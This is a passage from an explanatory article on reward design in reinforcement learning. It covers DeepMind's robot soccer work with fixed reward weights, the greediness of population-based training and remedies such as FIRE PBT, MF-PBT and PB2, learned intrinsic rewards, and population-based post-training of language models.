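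This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a larger population. They could also have added the teamwork rewards at a very small fixed weight. If those players had matched the standard ones, it would be clearer that the problem was the search for weights rather than the rewards themselves. As it stands, the result shows that adding a reward for evolution to tune can make players worse, even when the reward describes something the designers want and evolution can reduce its weight.

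### Real robots and fixed weights

By the time *Science Robotics* published *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* in August 2022, DeepMind had used similar movement networks to make real robots walk and dribble a ball. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues then trained 51-centimetre-tall robots to play one-on-one soccer in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained the policy in simulation and ran it on the real robots without further training.

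The method kept the drilled skills, of which there were now two: getting up and scoring against an untrained opponent. It dropped the evolving population. Each agent learned by self-play against earlier versions of itself, with a single discount factor of 0.99 and these fixed weights:

| Reward or penalty in full matches | Weight |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 1,000 |
| Conceding a goal | 1,000 |
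| Moving into a nearby opponent | 1 |
| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area | 0.5 |
| Forward speed | 0.1 |
| Speed towards the ball | 0.05 |
| Staying upright | 0.02 |
| Strain on the knees | 0.01 |

Haarnoja and colleagues tuned the reward weights through "an extensive hyperparameter search" but kept them fixed throughout each stage of training. The very large weight on goals makes up for the short horizon, which is only 2.5 seconds at 40 decisions a second. A robot running straight at the ball at half a metre per second earns 0.075 per step from the two speed rewards, or about 7.5 in total after discounting. A goal ten seconds away is still worth more than that, at about 18.

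Researchers also changed some reward weights by hand between stages. They set the penalty for conceding to zero while the robot learned to score, because its untrained opponent fell over almost at once and posed no threat. They raised it to 1,000 for full matches. In the 2019 soccer agents, evolution had likewise made this penalty small early on and larger later.

Simulated match results would have been a poor guide for evolving this list, as two of the rewards show. In early tests, powerful kicks and strides often broke the gears in the robots' knees. The robots also learned to lean forwards, which made them faster in simulation but often made the real ones fall. The researchers added the knee penalty and the reward for staying upright to prevent these problems. An outer loop that counted only simulated wins would probably have weakened both, since knees don't break in simulation and leaning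 forwards helps there. Fitness would have to include damage or results from real matches to evolve such weights sensibly.

Haarnoja and colleagues' self-play was sometimes unstable, and they write that population-based training could have made it more stable and improved play against opponents. They also mention other ways to balance the rewards, such as algorithms that treat each reward as a separate objective or turn some of them into constraints.

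Tests of individual rewards also show how much the best list depends on the task. Without the reward for forward speed, the robot did not learn to score at all. Without the reward for moving towards the ball, it took longer to learn to score but ended up slightly better, though in full matches it did slightly worse. When they removed the drilled skills, the old failure returned. The robot rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg when rewarded for goals alone, but got up and stood still when given the full list, which penalises lying on the ground.

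The final policy walked 181% faster than the robot's scripted controller and took 63% less time to get up. When it had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real robot. A fixed, carefully tuned reward was therefore enough for a demanding version of the game, although one-against-one play requires no teamwork.

The researchers tried two against two in preliminary experiments. A player learned to stay away from the ball when its teammate was closer, as the simulated humanoids did, but it also moved less nimbly. The researchers give no figures, but the result suggests that players can learn this simple form of cooperation without an evolving population.

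In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) kept the same rewards for a robot that had to play using its own camera. The earlier robots had received the positions of the ball and the opponent from a motion-capture system. The new policy received images of 40 by 30 pixels and needed a memory to keep track of what was out of view. It learned to search for the ball and follow it with its head, although it got no reward for looking. In simulation it scored in 86% of penalty attempts, compared with 82% for the version that received exact positions. On the real robot it scored in 40%, compared with 58% for the version with exact positions.

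Tirumala and colleagues gave the same list of reward weights to an agent with different senses and a memory, and it played similarly in simulation. Different weights might have suited the camera-guided robot better, but a fixed list is easy to reuse this way. In the evolving scheme, a new agent would normally start from random weights and search again.

Later robot soccer work has continued to train skills separately and combine them. However, *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which one policy learns the whole behaviour, as a major shift in humanoid soccer. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) first trains four-legged robots to walk, dribble and kick, then trains a second policy for strategy by playing against a mixture of past opponents. The teams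 learned to pass, intercept and change roles. *SkillX* (2026) trains a single policy to dribble, trap and shoot on command, with a separate critic for each skill, similar to the separate estimates for each reward channel in DeepMind's 2019 agents. Neither the abstract of the four-legged study nor that of *SkillX* describes how the designers chose the reward weights or presents evolving them as part of the method.

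## What are the weaknesses of evolving rewards, and what has been done about them?

In their 2018 paper on Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged that population-based training is greedy and that keeping a population varied is difficult. Evolution also searches the reward weights slowly, and people still choose the events that the weights apply to. Later researchers found partial remedies for these problems, but most tuned settings such as the learning rate in tasks with a fixed score, so it's uncertain how well these remedies would carry over to reward weights in a team game.

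### Settings that pay off too soon

Population-based training ranks agents by their current performance, so a setting that helps immediately can push out one that would have helped more later. The learning rate is the usual example. A high rate keeps a network moving between different solutions, and lowering it raises the score almost at once by letting the network settle into the nearest one. Agents with lower rates therefore rank higher, and the population can keep lowering the rate until no agent moves far enough to find a better solution.

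Reward weights could cause the same problem. Suppose an agent's new weights encourage it to defend its base. It may lose more matches at first, while it unlearns some attacking habits, and start to win more only after 20,000 matches. But the Capture the Flag system can compare it with other agents after 1,000 matches and, if it is far enough behind, overwrite it with a copy of an agent that was better in the short run.

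Greedy selection also weakens one piece of evidence from soccer. In three separate runs, evolution changed the critic's learning rate and the bonus for varied actions in consistent ways, which suggests that selection was acting on them. But the changes could be consistent because selection favored the same short-term gains in every run. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) identifies the learning rate and the settings that control exploration as especially prone to greedy selection, because lowering them often brings immediate gains.

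### Selecting agents for how fast they improve

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) introduced FIRE PBT, a method meant to protect settings that help only later in training. It splits the population into groups. One group works as before, copying the networks with the highest current scores. FIRE PBT evaluates the networks in each of the other groups by how quickly they improve after switching to the settings of the next group in line.

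Extra networks called evaluators carry out this test. An evaluator copies a network from one group, trains it with the settings of the next group's best member, and records its scores. If the evaluator does significantly better than that member, the member replaces its own network with the evaluator's. A successful network can therefore train with a high learning rate in one group and move to a lower rate in another.

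To compare two evaluators fairly, the method waits until both have reached the same score, then compares them over the same number of steps. If one starts at 60% accuracy and the other at 50%, the comparison begins when the second reaches 60%. Dalibard and Jaderberg assume that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

"Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training" tested its method, FIRE PBT, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with five runs of 50 networks. New networks trained with the learning-rate schedules from ordinary population-based training reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the schedules from FIRE PBT and 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. FIRE PBT thus recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to greediness, but it only matched the hand-tuned schedule. It also learned faster and reached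 higher scores than ordinary population-based training on two simulated walking tasks, with three runs of each.

Using this method in Capture the Flag would require a different measure of skill, because matches between agents that improve together don't show how fast either is improving. Agents could be tested against fixed opponents instead. Saved copies of earlier agents would work better than scripted bots, because the FTW agents beat mid-level bots too easily for the results to distinguish one strong agent from another, but testing against saved copies would require extra matches.

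Changing the reward table could also distort the improvement curve. Even if the new weights are better, the agent may improve slowly until its estimates of future reward adjust to them.

### Evolving at several speeds

Doulazmi and colleagues attribute greediness largely to how often the outer loop acts. Frequent comparisons remove poor settings quickly but leave little time for the benefits of good ones to appear. Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which evolve every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million training steps. Comparison with the slower groups shows whether the faster ones have converged on an inferior solution.

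Agents can also copy from agents in other groups. An agent in a fast group that falls behind one from a slower group can copy that agent's network and settings, but an agent in a slow group that falls behind one from a faster group copies only the network. The slow group then gains the skill without the settings that may have produced it greedily. If those settings included reward weights, this rule would also make it harder for a bad weight to spread with a good policy.

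The researchers trained simulated bodies to move, tuning only the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions. They compared MF-PBT with ordinary population-based training (PBT), which evolved every million steps, and with random search, in which 32 agents keep their starting settings and never copy one another. The table shows the best agent's average score over seven runs, excluding extreme results.

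| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

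PBT roughly kept pace with random search early on, but by a billion steps it had fallen behind on four of the five tasks. On Walker2D it gained only 48 points over the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. In one Humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues explain that Humanoid agents can settle into gaits that score well but leave little room to improve, such as running on one leg, and that an agent scores much worse for a while if it tries to change its gait.

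In these tests, PBT evolved its agents after every 0.1% of the billion steps, and the slowest group in MF-PBT evolved after every 5%. The Capture the Flag agents could change after every 1,000 of 450,000 matches, or about 0.2% of training, and the soccer agents after every 0.8%, so both projects were near the fast end of this range. Changing this often may not have hurt either project, because the tasks differ and both copied an agent only when another was rated sufficiently higher. But the interval is worth testing, and neither project published such a test. The best interval varied even among the walking tasks. It was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah.

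Splitting a population works only if the population is large enough. Doulazmi and colleagues got significantly better results with 32 agents than with 16, the number in DeepMind's humanoid soccer populations. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) instead uses a single small population and changes the interval over time. When progress stalls, the method restarts with a longer interval. It shrinks the weights of half the networks and adds noise to them, which preserves some of what those networks learned. The other half start from scratch. On average over eight tasks, this method matched or beat five earlier versions of population-based training, using only as much training as eight full runs.

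In a competitive game, a network restarted from scratch would lose almost every time to opponents that had already played hundreds of thousands of matches. The outer loop would replace it long before anyone could tell whether its new rewards were any good, unless restarted networks first played each other.

### When copying makes the agents alike

Every time one agent replaces another, the population loses a policy that may have been worth keeping. In the 2017 paper on population-based training, Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave less consistent and sometimes worse results, because a small population soon loses its diversity.

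To separate this problem from the effects of bad settings, Doulazmi and colleagues gave all 32 agents the same fixed settings and let evolution copy only the networks. On some tasks, this population still did worse than 32 agents trained separately. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying helped, but tuning the settings as well made the results worse. Copying and tuning can therefore each hurt results on their own.

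The same experiment shows that copying can raise scores even when there is nothing to tune, because it spreads the networks of agents that happened to learn well. Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that an appreciable share of the gains from population methods comes from copying lucky agents. This does not undermine the main evidence for evolved rewards in Capture the Flag, because the populations that captured 14 and 23 flags per match both copied successful agents.

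A more cautious replacement rule can slow the loss of variety. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied population-based training to language models that learn from tasks a program can check, such as logic puzzles. Their system considers changes only for models in the bottom quarter. If one of these models is moderately behind the best, the system changes its settings but keeps its network. The system replaces the network with a copy of another only if the model is far behind. Under a similar rule, a Capture the Flag agent that was losing could have received new reward weights without losing its policy.

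Xu and colleagues also rank their models on tasks that the models don't train on, which guards against a population that scores well only on its own measures. They use a third set of tasks only for the final results. The ranking is still noisy. On one ranking set of 229 puzzles, chance alone shifts the score of a model with 75% accuracy by about 3 percentage points either way if it attempts each puzzle once. Differences of a point or two mean little, which is another reason to replace only models that are far behind.

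A game between agents has no such separate test. DeepMind's humanoid soccer project used Nash averaging to keep large numbers of nearly identical agents from dominating the ratings, but the ratings still came from matches within the population. No rating method can penalise a weakness that none of the available opponents exploits. Outside opponents would help, and so would a separate group of agents trained to beat the main population.

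### Choosing the next settings with a model

Changing settings by 20% at random does not use the results of earlier changes. Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, replaced the random step with a statistical model. Their method, PB2, still copies good networks over bad ones, but it also records how much each agent improved under its settings and uses that record to predict the improvement from untried settings.

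The model, called a Gaussian process, gives two numbers for any settings x. One is the predicted improvement μ(x), and the other is the uncertainty of the prediction, σ(x). PB2 picks the settings with the highest value of

μ(x) + √β σ(x)

where β controls how much it favours uncertain options. Suppose it were choosing a reward weight for captures. At a weight of 2, the model predicts a gain of 10 points with an uncertainty of 2. At a weight of 6, it predicts 7 with an uncertainty of 6. If √β is 1, the values are 12 and 13, so the next agent tries 6. PB2 then lowers the uncertainty around 6, because an agent is already testing it. If the uncertainty there falls to 2, the value drops to 9, and the following agent tries 2. This stops the whole population from running the same experiment.

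The model also gives older results less weight, because the best settings change as the agents learn. A parameter ω (omega) sets how fast this weight falls. The model multiplies the assumed similarity between two results n rounds apart by (1 − ω)^(n/2). If ω is 0.1, the multiplier for results ten rounds apart is about 0.59.

PB2 can jump to any value in the allowed range, whereas a Capture the Flag weight needed about 25 upward steps in a row to get from the bottom of its range to the top. PB2's advantage was largest in small populations. With four agents, it beat ordinary population-based training on three of four control tasks, by 24%, 48% and 57%, and did 8% worse on the fourth. Even random search beat ordinary population-based training on the three tasks PB2 won. With eight agents, PB2's lead was 5% on one task and 11% on another. When the allowed range included many bad values, PB2 scored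 203 on a walking task and ordinary population-based training scored −12. A designer who doesn't know the right range for a reward weight faces the same difficulty.

PB2 is still greedy. Parker-Holder and colleagues proved that, if the best settings change slowly enough, its average shortfall against the best choice in each round shrinks towards zero. But the best choice in each round may not lead to the best final result. Suppose setting A brings a gain of 5 now and allows only 1 more later, while setting B brings 2 now and allows 8 more later. A is the best choice in the first round, but it gives a total of 6 instead of 10.

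Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, showed that the guarantee for PB2 and related methods concerns the greedy sequence of settings, although earlier papers had claimed that it concerned the optimal one. They also compared five versions of population-based training and found that the model-based ones tended to be greedier than the others. Greediness helps when quick gains lead to good final results and hurts when they don't, so no version was best overall. Doulazmi and colleagues found that PB2 fell behind random search in their long runs, though they used 32 agents and PB2 was designed for smaller populations.

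In its walking and control tests, PB2 tuned four settings. The Capture the Flag agents had 21 (13 reward weights and eight others), so each round of 30 agents would have given PB2's model little more than one result per setting. Data from earlier tasks could supplement these results. *Meta-Learning Population-Based Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Hog, 2025) describes a version of PB2 that learns its model partly from other environments and outperforms the original in two families of tasks. However, a new team game may have no suitable earlier tasks to learn from.

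### Learning the reward by gradient

Evolution needs many agents to find out whether a reward weight should go up or down. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that a single agent can calculate this while it learns. Their agent has a policy network and a second network that produces an internal reward. The policy network learns from the sum of the task reward and the internal reward, while the reward network learns to increase only the task reward.

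Each round has two updates. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning:

θ′ = θ + α ∇θ J_both(θ)

Here J_both is the expected return from both rewards, ∇θ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the learning rate. The second update changes the internal reward:

η′ = η + β ∇θ′ J_task(θ′) ∇η θ′

The factor ∇η θ′ measures how a small change to the internal reward would have changed the new policy. The factor ∇θ′ J_task(θ′) measures how a change in that policy would affect the task's reward, and β is now the learning rate of the reward network.

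Suppose each network has a single number, θ for the policy and η for the internal reward. Suppose also that raising η by 1 would have moved the new policy's θ up by 0.02, and that each unit of θ adds 3 to the expected task reward. Multiplying these gives 0.06, so with β at 0.5, η rises by 0.03. If a higher θ instead lowered the task reward by 3 per unit, η would fall by 0.03. Repeated falls can take η below zero and turn a reward into a penalty, which could not happen in the Capture the Flag system. To avoid playing a second episode for each update, the researchers reuse the first episode and correct for how likely the new policy is to take the same actions.

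Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari video games. Agents trained with it outscored agents trained on the game's score alone in all 15, and by more than 10% in nine. They tuned two extra settings for each game but left the comparison agent at its defaults, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. A constant bonus for staying alive did better than the learned reward in two games.

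They also trained simulated bodies that received the task's reward only every 20 steps. Learned rewards helped on four of five tasks and hurt on the fifth, Ant. In another test, closer to Capture the Flag, the policy received only the internal reward. Compared with using both rewards, it did about as well on three tasks, better on HalfCheetah and worse on Hopper. A policy can therefore learn from the internal reward alone, as long as the reward network still has access to the task's reward.

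But a delay of 20 steps is short compared with the 4,500 decisions in a Capture the Flag match. The method must also estimate how each change to the policy affects the task's reward. If that reward is a single match result, the estimate is subject to the same noise and discounting that stopped the results-only agent from learning. The method is also short-sighted in much the same way as population-based training, because it evaluates an internal reward by its effect on the next version of the policy.

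### A reward for a whole lifetime

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to an agent's entire period of learning, or lifetime. The aim is to learn an internal reward that maximises the total task reward over the lifetime, much as in the theory of Singh and colleagues. The reward network's input is everything the agent has experienced, including earlier episodes. Calculating the reward's effect exactly would require tracing it through thousands of policy updates, so the researchers trace it through a limited number and train another network to estimate the task reward still to come.

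Every lifetime begins with a new, random policy, and only the reward network carries over. This prevents hitchhiking, where a bad reward survives because it is attached to a policy that already plays well. However, the agent has to relearn its skills in each lifetime. This was practical in small grid worlds, but a single Capture the Flag agent needs about 450,000 matches for one lifetime.

In one grid world, the agent had 200 episodes to find a hidden goal and return to it. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places only until it found the goal. In another, it had to collect a key before opening one of three boxes. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration. In a third, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the internal reward began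 to penalise the agent's current habit, which a fixed table of event weights couldn't do, and this helped the agent change its behaviour quickly.

The learned rewards also helped agents with reversed controls, agents with added diagonal moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. A learned reward can therefore be reused with different agents, at least when it is trained with many different policies. But when neither the controls nor the algorithm changed, transferring a trained policy worked better than using the learned reward, because the agents didn't have to start from scratch.

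### Who chooses the events?

Zheng and colleagues' reward networks need no hand-picked list like the 13 events in Capture the Flag. In Atari, the network computes a reward directly from the screen and the chosen action, so it can reward situations that nobody thought to list. But the search is much larger, because it has to learn a whole network's weights instead of 13 numbers, and the result is harder to interpret. With 13 numbers, a person can see from a table that an agent earns twice as much for a tag as for a pick-up. To understand the Atari rewards, the researchers had to collect 100,000 steps of play per game and measure which actions earned the most.

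Language models can also reduce the designer's work by writing a reward as readable code and suggesting measurements to include. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that after the first draft they mainly adjust coefficients, which is much the same problem that DeepMind gave to its outer loop. The two methods could be combined, with a language model proposing the events and evolution setting their weights. A longer list of events isn't always better, though, since two extra rewards for teamwork made the humanoid soccer players weaker.

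A language model could also run the outer loop, choosing which agents to copy and what to change. Xu and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that current systems were fragile and that the results depended heavily on the instructions and on which language model was used.

### Would a fixed reward have been enough?

Agents can learn to play well without evolved rewards. OpenAI Five is the clearest example, a strong team trained with a hand-written reward. DeepMind's robot soccer players also learned from fixed reward weights, though only after an extensive search for good ones. Neither project shows how many attempts less knowledgeable developers would need to find a reward that works.

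The work on language models includes two experiments of a kind missing for Capture the Flag. Xu and colleagues evolved settings of the learning process but did not change the reward, so the results apply to rewards only by analogy. In one experiment, they trained eight models on logic puzzles in three ways, starting from either well-tuned or poor settings. The table gives average accuracy near the end of training.

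| Training | Well-tuned start | Poor start |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, no copying | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Copying brought the whole benefit when the starting settings were good. When they were poor, copying alone still recovered most of the lost accuracy, and changing the settings recovered much of the rest. If reward weights behave the same way, evolving them is worthwhile mainly when the designer's first guess is bad. The Capture the Flag agents began with random weights, so their outer loop had plenty to correct. If they had begun with sensible hand-written weights, a population that only copied might have done nearly as well.

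The other experiment tested whether the final settings were good on their own. The researchers took a population trained on a mixture of mathematics, programming and other tasks, and combined its final settings into one fixed set, mostly by taking the median. They then trained eight new models from scratch with these settings. The new models did better than models with the original settings, but worse than the evolving population. Some of the benefit therefore came from settings that anyone could reuse, and the rest depended on copying networks or changing settings during training.

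### What these methods cost and who uses them

| Method | What the researchers trained | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE PBT (Dalibard and Jaderberg) | 50 image classifiers | 200 core-days on Google's TPU v3 chips |
| FIRE PBT (Dalibard and Jaderberg) | 50 simulated walkers | 160 core-days on TPU v2 chips and 160,000 CPU-days |
| PB2 (Parker-Holder and colleagues) | 4 to 16 small control agents | One 32-core machine |
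| MF-PBT (Doulazmi and colleagues) | 32 simulated humanoids, 3 billion steps | About 30 hours on two Nvidia A100 chips |
| Population-based post-training (Xu and colleagues) | 8 language models | 2,112 to 2,880 hours on Nvidia B200 chips |

The figures come from different tasks and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The figures for the two sets of simulated walkers differ mostly because the MF-PBT experiments had faster simulation, with the physics running on the same chips as the learning.

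Population-based training is still in use in 2026. Ray, a software library for running many training jobs at once, includes it, and Chebykin and colleagues presented their restarting version at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. It remains unusual for language models, according to Xu and colleagues, who describe their study as one of the first systematic ones. The 2026 work mostly concerns settings such as the learning rate, and evolving the reward is less common.

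Users of the standard tools also have to deal with greediness themselves. By default, Ray's *PopulationBasedTraining* checks whether to copy and change settings after every 60 seconds of training, whatever the task. It improves on the Capture the Flag system by drawing a new value for a setting a quarter of the time, instead of adjusting the old one, so a weight that starts far from a good value can reach it in a single step.
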